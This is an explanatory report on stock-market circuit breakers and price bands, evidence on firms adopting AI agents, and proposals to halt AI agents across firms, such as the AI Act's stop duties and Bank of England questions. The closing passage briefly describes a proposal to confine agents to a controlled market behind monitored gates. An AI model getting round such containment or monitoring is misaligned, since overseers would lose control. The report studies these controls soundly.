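In 2025, US shares and funds entered this countdown 97,195 times, and 10,763 of those cases led to a pause. Pauses were 22.5% more common than in 2024. The plan covered roughly 10,800 securities, and pauses took up about one minute in every 20,000 of their trading time. Among the thousand or so largest companies, there was less than one pause a day.

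The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. Its evidence mainly compares one year with the previous one, so it can't show how prices would have moved without the bands. But the bands do fix the fault of 2010, when sellers could avoid the NYSE's slowdown by going to another exchange, because every exchange now has to apply the same limits. When the Texas Stock Exchange applied to open, regulators made joining the plan a condition of approval, and in June 2026 the SEC (2026) published the exchange's application to join.

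The plan had no substantive amendments in 2025, but it changed in 2026 because exchanges wanted to open at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) set price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., due to start on 6 December. The lower band is 20% below the day's closing price or the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $50 and last sold at $54 as of 7:45 p.m. could therefore trade overnight between $40 and $64.80.

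Reaching a band overnight doesn't automatically pause trading. The exchange that lists a share can halt it, and the halt lasts until the overnight session ends. According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), overnight trading through brokerages and banks was only 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter of 2026. The SEC expects the exchanges to collect evidence from the new sessions before they propose permanent rules.

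### Stopping the whole market

The US market-wide circuit breakers halt trading when the S&P 500 falls a set percentage below the previous day's close. A 7% fall halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall halts it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes what happens in a halt. From 9:30 a.m., a central data processor checks the index every second. If the index falls far enough, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each share's listing exchange orders a halt. This stops trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 kinds of option. Traders can generally still submit and cancel orders, which wait in a queue. After 15 minutes, each share's listing exchange reopens trading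 with an auction that matches the waiting orders, and other exchanges then resume trading in the share.

Futures on share indexes trade on CME, which doesn't receive the share exchanges' data feed. In March 2020 its staff learned of each halt on a conference call with the NYSE and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Roughly 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. CME now reopens these futures five minutes before the shares reopen, so traders have a recent price to go by.

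Exchanges introduced the system in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day, and have changed the thresholds several times since. In October 1997, declines of 4.54% and about 7% in the Dow Jones index set off two halts in one afternoon, and the second closed the market for the day. Exchanges decided these limits were too low and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the Flash Crash, the index fell about 9% without a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have caused one, because the rule stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. and the crash began two minutes later. Exchanges adopted the current thresholds as a trial in 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022.

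A market-wide halt prevents rivals from profiting when a firm stops trading, which a kill switch can't do. If all ten firms in the sniping example have to stop, each loses its 77 cents per jump and none of the others collects the money. But a 15-minute halt doesn't give any of them a reason to stop paying for speed, because they still own the same cables and computers, and the fastest firm still has its advantage when trading resumes.

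### The four halts of March 2020

The current breakers first went off when the coronavirus pandemic reached the US. All four halts came at the 7% threshold.

| Date | Halt began | Trading began to resume | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
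| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The SEC asked the exchanges to review these events. Their MWCB Working Group concluded that the breakers had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. After each halt, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes, and quoted prices soon became about as steady as on other days of that turbulent spring. The group also found that the opening and reopening auctions on the first three days, taken together, had about as much trading as a normal January opening.

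The exchanges were judging their own system, and much of their evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the halts. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices usually move most, so the market would probably have calmed somewhat anyway. The review has stronger evidence that firms came back. In most groups of securities, the five firms that had traded most in January's auctions had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones. In the E-mini in 2010, by contrast, many of the slower market makers left after the halt.

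*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is a stronger test because it compares changes around the halts with changes in a control group. Immediately after markets reopened, the halts made prices more volatile and spreads wider. But they increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest. The halts succeeded if their aim was to give buyers time to arrive, though anyone who had to sell in the first minutes did so on worse terms. The exchanges' own trade group also judged the halts favourably, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

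Coordination was weaker outside normal hours. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver points out that no common rules covered shares and futures before the market opened. S&P 500 futures had a 5% limit overnight, while funds tracking the same index could keep falling. At times in March 2020 their prices differed by more than 2%. CME has since widened its overnight limit to 7%, which matches the first market-wide threshold.

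### Selling before the door closes

A halt protects a firm that wants to pause, but it also prevents other firms from selling when they want to. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts and so bring it on sooner, which economists call the *magnet effect*.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. An invented example shows one reason investors might sell before a halt. An investor has $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. While the market is open, it can keep its debt under control by selling a little whenever prices fall, but during a halt it can't. If the shares could lose 40% of their value before trading resumes, they might be worth only $180, less than the debt. To be sure of covering the debt, the investor has to sell $50 of shares and repay $50 of the loan before the halt begins. If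 many investors do the same, they have to sell to people who value the shares less, so the price falls closer to the threshold that triggers a halt. This gives other borrowers a reason to sell.

In the model, as the market nears the threshold for a halt, prices become much more volatile and trading surges. In an earlier draft of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) conclude that having a breaker raises the chance of reaching the price that triggers it. The later paper also finds support for these predictions in market data. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers used S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from a halt. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

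China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known case against circuit breakers. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in an index of large companies and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rules' first day, the market hit both thresholds. It hit both again on 7 January after less than 15 minutes of trading, and regulators suspended the rules from the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise prices and added to volatility and speculation.

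The distance between the thresholds may have mattered more than the halts themselves.

| | First halt | Next threshold | Effect of the next threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.54% | About 7% | Closed for the day, because it was late afternoon | Reached 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closed for the day | Reached within minutes of reopening, twice |
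| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | Another 15-minute halt | Never reached |

After the first halt, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from trading until the next day. In the US in 2020, the market had to fall another six points to trigger a second halt, which would also be short. But the markets differed in many other ways, including the large share of trading done by individuals in China, so three episodes aren't enough to settle the question.

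The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and then rose without reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell as far as 12.18% below the previous close without reaching 13%. The group also argued that the 7% threshold had not been pulling prices toward it, because they kept falling after the 7% halts.

That last argument is weak, since investors may rush to sell before a halt even if the news justifies a much larger fall. Of the five days on which the index fell at least 6% under the present system, it fell at least 7% on four. A magnet effect or terrible news could explain this. Comparing that rate with how often 6% falls became 7% falls before 1988, when there were no breakers, would help to show which.

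On three of the four mornings, futures had reached their overnight limit before the stock market opened, so the bad news was already known. 18 March is a better test because the market fell gradually for about two hours. In the last few minutes before the halt, market makers were offering about as many shares at the best prices as in January, so they don't appear to have been rushing to withdraw. But prices were moving more than usual, as the magnet effect would predict. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy also found mixed evidence. Price falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold, yet on three of the four days the market then stayed near it for most of the remaining session.

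Buyers may also hurry when a halt is near. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares that rose to their daily price ceiling during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. Only a small group of shares behaved this way.

If the magnet effect is real, a circuit breaker postpones a rush to sell but also starts an earlier one, because each trader wants to act before the halt. That incentive is stronger when others are already selling. Programs that react within milliseconds would be well placed to act first.

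### Duties to keep trading

Regulators also worry about market makers leaving too soon. The EU's RTS 8, as adopted in 2016, applies to firms whose algorithms offer both to buy and to sell at competitive prices for at least half of the trading day, on at least half of the days in a month. These firms must sign an agreement with the exchange to keep quoting for at least half of each day's trading hours.

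In exceptional circumstances, a firm can stop trading without breaking this agreement. These include war, cyber sabotage, disorderly trading and volatility extreme enough to halt trading in most instruments in that part of the market. A failure of the firm's own technology also counts, so RTS 8 doesn't force a firm to leave a broken program running. Exchanges must offer market makers incentives to keep trading in less extreme conditions, including just after a halt in a particular share.

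The duty is fairly light. On an exchange that is open for eight and a half hours, a firm that has quoted since the morning can stop at a quarter past one. It can also end the duty by giving up market making altogether. RTS 8 might discourage firms from quoting for long enough that the duty applies to them.

US rules control the price of a market maker's quotes more than their timing. After the Flash Crash, the SEC banned the stub quotes at which some shares had traded for a penny. A market maker in a large company's shares now generally has to quote within 8% of the best available price. If the best offer to buy is $10, it can comply by offering to buy at $9.20. But the 5% price bands would usually prevent anyone from selling at $9.20 until the bands had moved down. During a sudden fall, a market maker can therefore meet its duty while buying almost nothing.

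Neither set of rules makes a firm buy in a crash at a price it considers too high. The duties make it slightly harder to withdraw for a few hours, but they do little to stop a firm from leaving the business.

### Why competitors may stop together

Competing exchanges agree not to let a share trade below a certain price, and they all close at the same moment. Competitors in most industries would risk an antitrust suit for doing this. Exchanges can do it because US law treats them as *self-regulatory organisations*, which write and enforce rules for their members under the SEC's supervision.

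Each exchange adopted the market-wide circuit breakers as its own rule, in matching terms and with the SEC's approval. The price bands are instead a joint plan under Section 11A of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the SEC authorise or require exchanges to act together on matters where they share authority. A committee of one representative from each exchange and one from FINRA, the brokers' regulator, runs the plan, and the SEC must approve any amendment.

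The Exchange Act gives exchanges no general exemption from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the NYSE had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange because nothing in securities law required it to act so arbitrarily. An exchange therefore has good reason to set out in advance when it will cut off a member.

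Later rulings protected conduct from antitrust suits when the SEC closely supervised it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected a suit over fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to review them and had used it. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Court asked whether regulators had authority over the conduct and were exercising it, whether antitrust law might impose conflicting demands, and whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates. Price bands and market-wide halts seem to fit these conditions well.

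Competing trading firms, including Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu, advised on the exchanges' review through the MWCB Working Group, which was preparing a study for the SEC. If the same firms had privately agreed to slow their programs, they would have had a much weaker defence, because no regulator would have approved or supervised the agreement.

The EU has no equivalent of the US market-wide breaker. Each exchange must be able to halt trading after a large price move, but it sets its own thresholds. If an important exchange halts a share, it must tell its regulator, which can coordinate a wider response. PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* reports that ESMA's proposed standards give exchanges more guidance on choosing thresholds and clearer duties to disclose them. The standards could make halts more similar across Europe without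 making them simultaneous.

The SEC can approve a joint rule fairly quickly when the exchanges already agree. It approved the overnight price bands ten weeks after the exchanges applied, and nobody commented on the proposal.

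## What firms using AI agents report

Few firms outside high-frequency trading seem to be locked into AI agents yet. Most firms that use AI use it for only a few tasks, and many of those with agents are still piloting them. Some companies that replaced staff with AI have brought people back without waiting for competitors to do the same. But surveys mostly measure how many firms use AI, not what a firm would lose by stopping.

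### How many firms use AI

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest survey, with answers from about 117,000 businesses that the US Census Bureau contacted over the winter of 2025–26. In November 2026, the German statistical office Destatis published new figures in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and Statistics Finland did so in *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

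| Source | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US employers outside farming | 18% |
| Destatis | German firms with at least 10 staff | 37%, up from 26% in 2025 |
| Statistics Finland | Finnish enterprises | 55%, up 17 points in a year |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% |

The US figure has since risen slightly, to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's description of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

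Much of the spread comes from whether surveys count all firms equally or weight them by employment. Suppose one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't. Then 10% of firms use AI, but that one firm employs 91% of workers. Weighting by employment raises the American figure from 18% to 32%. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford economists, notes that the gaps between US surveys narrow considerably when all are weighted this way.

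Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

None of these figures counts AI agents. By far the most common use of generative AI among American workers is writing or editing, and 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. A firm that lost its chatbot would do its paperwork more slowly, which is a much smaller harm than a market maker would suffer by losing every race.

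### What the 52% figure counts

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of finance firms had adopted "agentic AI", which is the most quoted figure for agents. The centre defines agentic AI as systems that "pursue objectives through autonomous, multi-step sequences of actions". This definition doesn't specify whether a person approves each action, so some of these systems may not be automated agents in the sense used here.

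The centre received answers from 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were financial technology companies (fintechs) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. The centre sorted their use of AI into five stages: very limited or none, exploring, piloting, scaling and transforming. The 52% combines the last three stages. It includes the 29% of firms that were piloting agents and the 23%, or about 80 firms, that had moved beyond pilots.

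News reports have blurred this distinction. Seers, writing for Reuters in June 2026, reported that 52% of finance firms were "already using" agentic AI. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), a summary from Cambridge Judge Business School, part of the centre's own university, used the more accurate word "experimenting". A firm running a pilot usually still has the people and procedures that the agent might replace, so it can easily stop using the agent.

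Even the 23% may be too high for finance as a whole. The centre recruited volunteers through its partners and LinkedIn, and it warns that firms most interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Fintechs made up 58% of the sample and reported more use of agents than traditional institutions (57% against 45%). If they had been only a fifth of the sample, the overall figure for agent use would have been about 47%. However, a separate survey by NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware, found that 21% of financial institutions had deployed agents, which is close to the Cambridge figure, though its respondents may have been just as interested in AI.

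Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to take claims about AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no good way to measure the return. Banks seem to have trouble measuring the return themselves. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of all firms and 76% of large institutions found it hard to measure the value of their AI.

### Why trading desks are behind software teams

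Adoption differs so much between tasks that a single figure for a firm, let alone an industry, can mislead. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 42% of finance firms had fully deployed some form of AI in software engineering, and another 33% were developing or testing it. In customer support, 74% had deployed or were piloting AI. For climate risk, only 3.4% had deployed it and 9.1% were piloting it.

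Trading firms have relied on algorithms for decades, but traders don't expect agents to replace them soon. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a November article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. In the speech that Seers covered, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly.

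Traders have an interest in believing they are hard to replace, and some of their managers disagree. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, another Risk.net article, senior figures at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm say hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading are ready for automation. One manager wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager.

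Both groups could be right about different jobs. A conventional algorithm can already split up a large share order, so an AI agent would add little there. Negotiating a bond trade takes more judgement, so an agent could add more, but it would also have more chances to make an expensive mistake. Small investors have fewer people to answer to, which may be why some of them already trade through AI agents.

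Lock-in therefore varies by task. A firm can depend completely on automated agents for its share orders and still be free to drop the AI agents it is testing elsewhere.

### Do competitors push firms to adopt?

Many firms expect AI to change which companies lead their industry. In a 2020 survey by the Cambridge centre and the World Economic Forum, 42% of respondents thought the market would stay much as it was, compared with 8% in the 2026 survey. Yet only 14% of finance firms described their own AI as transformational for their strategy and competitive advantage.

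A manager who expects disruption might adopt AI whatever competitors did, as in Game A from the first section. To tell the two games apart, a survey would have to ask managers whether they would still want their agents if their main competitors gave theirs up. Managers might not know the answer. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

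Adoption also clusters by industry. In Finland, 96% of enterprises in publishing, content production and information technology services use AI. This clustering could arise because firms copy their rivals, or simply because AI is good at writing text and code.

Financial regulators offer a rough comparison because they have no competitors. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 of them and found that 28% were at least piloting agentic AI, about half the rate among firms. The centre attributes the difference partly to competition, but also to regulators' tighter budgets, slower purchasing rules and shortage of technical staff. Competition may therefore explain some of the gap, but these regulators were trying agents without that pressure.

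### Measured effects on profit and sales

If competitors' AI already put firms without it at a disadvantage, firms that use AI should be outperforming those that don't. The evidence for this is weak so far. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that American businesses that use AI more broadly perform better commercially. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that, among large technology companies, more advanced adopters have a higher market value relative to their assets. But successful companies can also afford to experiment, so neither result shows that AI caused the success.

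The Cambridge survey asked finance firms whether AI had raised their profits. The table groups the firms by their answer and their use of agents.

| Effect of AI on profit | Agents deployed | Agents in pilots | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased (112 firms) | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| No change (167 firms) | 18% | 36% | 46% |

The centre compares the 65% of profitable adopters that were piloting or using agents with the 18% of other firms that had deployed them. This exaggerates the difference because it counts pilots only in the first group. Counting pilots in both groups gives 65% and 54%. The centre also acknowledges that respondents may have been in charge of the AI projects, which would have given them reason to report good results.

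More than half the firms whose profits had not changed were nevertheless trying or using agents. Fear of competitors could explain this, but so could optimism about a new technology.

The SIEPR brief describes an experiment in Kenya, which is better evidence than a survey. Researchers gave entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. The less skilled ones ended up with lower revenue and profit than similar entrepreneurs without it, apparently because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their business. The assistant was a tool for advice, not an agent, but the result suggests that some firms would gain by giving up AI even if their competitors kept using it.

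The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%. Suppose this cuts a firm's total costs by about the same percentage, and competition forces firms to pass the saving on to customers. A firm with $100 million in sales and $95 million in costs would save about $1.3 million but lose as much revenue to lower prices, so its profit would stay at $5 million. If it then gave up AI while its competitors kept it, its profit would fall to about $3.7 million. A firm with the same sales but $99 million in costs would go from a profit of $1 million to a loss of about $0.4 million.

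As in "The AI Layoff Trap", each firm would give up about as much by going without AI whether or not its rivals had it, but if no rival had it, even the firm with thin margins would survive. The 1.4% forecast is an average, and the loss could be many times larger in tasks where agents do most of the work.

### Firms that stopped or reversed

Wilkins reports in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies* that AI use among American companies with more than 250 employees fell from nearly 14% in mid-June 2025 to under 12% in August, according to Census Bureau data. That November, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%.

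About one in seven of the large firms using AI must have stopped that summer, or more if other large firms started. But the Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, so a firm that didn't use AI during a two-week holiday would count as having stopped. Different firms also answer in different rounds, which adds some random variation.

The figures have since risen well above those levels, partly because the question is now broader. Because the wording changed, researchers can't tell how many of the firms that stopped later resumed. The Census Bureau asks each business to respond every 12 weeks for a year, so researchers could get a better count by following the same firms between rounds and recording how many switch from yes to no. They could then check whether those firms' sales suffered.

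Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and later that year said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

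In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system for callers. The finance workers' union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, and let the staff keep them.

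Both companies stepped back from replacing people without any agreement with competitors, which is evidence against the broad form of the claim. But neither gave up AI, and neither published the cost of its reversal, so the cases don't show whether a rival gained from it. The bank probably lost little because it reversed within weeks, before it had to hire replacements. In both cases the AI or the plan for it had also disappointed. A firm whose agents work well has less reason to return the work to people, and more to lose if it does.

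Public cases like these are probably unusual. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners to examine why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. Ethical concerns were one of a wide range of factors. Earlier research had concentrated on systems that organisations dropped after deployment because of harm, and mostly missed those that stopped earlier, for instance because money ran out. A firm that quietly ends a disappointing pilot is unlikely to make the news, so the public record probably understates how often firms withdraw and overstates how painful it is.

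### Departed staff and lost skill

A firm may still find it hard to go back for internal reasons, most obviously because the people who did the work have left. This is rare so far. In the US, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI, and that 66% of users relied on it solely to help people with their tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number.

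Job cuts may become more common as AI use spreads, because firms that use AI in more functions are more likely to report them. Firms can also lose staff without dismissing anyone. According to the SIEPR brief, human resources executives see AI's effect mainly in jobs that companies combine or never fill. Karim Awenat, who runs a trading team at the fund manager Invesco, complains in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* that automation has "gone too far" at investment firms and left trading desks short of junior staff.

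A monopolist that had stopped hiring juniors would have the same trouble finding experienced people ten years later. Competitors make the problem worse in one respect when they stop training juniors too, because a firm that regrets its cuts can no longer hire experienced people from them.

People who stay may forget how to do the work. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions picked the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators. These responses don't show that skills have declined. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which leaves them plenty of time to practise working without it.

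In one call centre, an AI assistant helped novices and less skilled agents resolve 30% more issues an hour, but did not help the most skilled. A novice who resolved 13 issues with the assistant would have resolved only 10 without it, so removing it would hurt most where staff had joined recently. A public agency with no competitors would face the same drop, because the drop doesn't depend on what other call centres do.

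### Rebuilt processes and supplier contracts

Firms often have to reorganise before a new technology pays off, and they may have to reorganise again to remove it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* predicts an initial mismatch between AI and existing management practices. Firms seem to deploy agents after much of this reorganisation. In the Cambridge survey, 34% of firms with mature AI use had deployed agents, twice the rate among other firms.

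Withdrawing agents already looks difficult in software development. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance observes that AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming ineffective. If a firm switched off its coding agents, its engineers would have to maintain programs that nobody on the staff had written or perhaps even read. This is lock-in in the strict sense, and a monopolist would face the same difficulty. Competition contributes at an earlier stage if a firm lets its agents write so much code because it fears launching products later than its rivals.

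Most firms outside finance and software have probably not reorganized their work around AI enough to make it hard to withdraw. A firm that uses AI only in marketing, for example, can go back to writing its own advertisements.

Dependence on AI suppliers is widespread but easy to confuse with dependence on agents. About 63% of the finance firms in the Cambridge survey run internal workflows on outside companies' AI models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. These shares total 168%, so many firms must have more than one supplier and could drop one fairly easily.

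A contract might make a firm keep paying for agents it no longer wants, but it would not usually make the firm use them. The sums are often small, since 53% of these firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, although the sample includes many small companies. A large bank with a long contract for both computing and software could owe much more. In either case, the firm would owe the money whether or not its competitors had agents. Suppliers bind a firm more tightly when its records and procedures exist only in a supplier's system, because the firm would have to extract them before it could return the work to people.

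### Customers and counterparties at machine speed

Competitors make it harder for a firm to withdraw its agents mainly by changing what customers expect. Once one insurer settles simple claims in a minute, customers may stop accepting a week's wait from the others. Customer support is the most common use of AI in the parts of finance that deal with clients, and fintechs are ahead of traditional institutions there, at 82% compared with 67%. If a bank's customers expect an instant answer because a fintech gives them one, the bank's loss from withdrawing its agents depends on its rivals, whereas a monopolist could make its customers wait.

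But some customers want a person involved. Klarna's customers wanted one available, and the traders in St. Clair's report expect relationships to protect their jobs. Barnes (*Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*, 2026) reports that senior bond traders at a conference in Boston accepted that their obligations to clients must limit how far they automate. A fund manager that has to justify a trade to a pension fund may win business by keeping a person in charge.

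The other side of a deal can also put pressure on a firm. Breeden said that agents in commerce typically recommend products, so for now a person usually makes the purchase. If agents begin to buy and negotiate on their own, a firm that relies on people may receive more requests than its staff can answer and may get worse terms. Hadfield and Koh point out that an owner can gain by handing a negotiation to somebody less eager to reach a deal, and that an AI agent's preferences are easier to choose than a human negotiator's.

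Suppose a seller would accept anything above $80 for a part that is worth $120 to the buyer. Two people might settle at $100. If the buyer sends an agent that visibly cannot pay more than $85, a human seller is better off taking $85 than losing the sale. The seller might then want an agent that refuses anything below $115. Even a monopolist could face this pressure to use an agent, because it comes from customers and suppliers.

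When both firms use agents, the agents cannot agree on a price, and the firms lose a trade worth a combined $40 to them. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to the bottom. Either firm could save the deal by withdrawing its agent alone, but it would then have to accept the other firm's price.

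## Proposals for halting or slowing AI agents together

Regulators have begun to ask how they could stop AI agents at many firms at once. The duties to stop AI systems in the EU's AI Act apply to each firm separately, and firms won't have to comply with them until December 2027 at the earliest. Proposals for a joint halt are still ideas, and most of them depend on finding something that can stop many firms' AI agents at once, as an exchange can halt trading for all its traders.

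### Duties to stop in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 (reproduced in humanoversaight's *Article 14*) requires these systems to be designed so that people can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, bringing them to a halt "in a safe state".

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers firms that use these systems. If a firm suspects that a system is dangerous even when people follow its instructions, the firm must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.

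Article 26 creates a duty to withdraw unilaterally. If a bank finds that its credit-scoring system rejects people because of where they were born, it has to switch the system off, while a rival with a different supplier can carry on. But the same system probably has the same fault at other banks, and the supplier and the authority can warn them once the first bank reports it. The duty could therefore work like a coordinated halt among the users of one product, although the article sets no common time for them to stop or restart.

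The EU postponed both duties through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Share trading and ordinary purchasing aren't on the list, so most agents that quote prices or buy supplies will fall outside these duties even after 2027.

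### What financial regulators are considering

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was one of several questions she raised for simulations to explore, including whether markets with AI agents are already resilient enough and whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives. The lawyer Kerry Berchem, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, describes the speech as referring to "the need for kill switches", which is stronger than what Breeden said.

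A regulator could halt all trading or only orders from AI agents. Halting all trading is simpler, and US exchanges already do it after a large fall in share prices. If only the agents were halted, exchanges would need to know which orders come from them, and competitors without agents could keep trading.

Trading would also have to restart differently under either version. Existing circuit breakers give traders time to check prices and find buyers, on the assumption that most of their systems work, but a 15-minute pause would not fix a faulty model. A market-wide halt would therefore need a kill switch for every firm using that model, and those firms might have to stay out until the supplier repaired it.

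The Bank of England wants to know whether AI agents would sell at the same time because they respond to news alike. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will put fund managers built on language models into a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The BIS also plans to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. In laboratory herding games, language models have tended to follow the crowd less than people do, but instructions to maximise profit can make them herd. If agents herd only when they share a model, regulators could encourage firms to use different ones and might seldom need a halt. The project studies how managers divide a portfolio, so it may reveal little about trading within milliseconds.

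Breeden's other proposals could make it easier for one firm to stop its agents. She asked whether banks need a way to take over one another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have been able to do under a programme launched in 2022. She was concerned mainly about cyberattacks, but the same arrangement could help a bank that had to switch off a faulty agent. Its customers could use a rival's service for a few days without moving their accounts.

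British regulators already have some power over AI suppliers, though it is meant to keep services running. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told a parliamentary committee in April that the Treasury could designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten financial stability. The Treasury had designated none by then. Computer Weekly reports that the committee had criticised regulators' "wait-and-see approach" and asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. Overseeing these suppliers could help regulators learn which firms depend on which models, which they would need to know before ordering a halt.

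In the United States, the CFTC (2026) chose AI and "agentic finance" as the subject of its first Frontier Forum, on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) lists two sessions, one on how advanced AI might change derivatives markets and one on which CFTC requirements apply when an agent acts for somebody else. The agenda included no regulatory decision. According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, asked the industry for its views and promised a "grounded" approach that took account of the risks.

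### Tiered circuit breakers

Five researchers at Google DeepMind propose a more detailed design in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They worry that many agents with limited skills could together become as capable as a single, much more powerful system that nobody had tested. They would confine agents to a controlled market, with monitored gates between it and the outside world.

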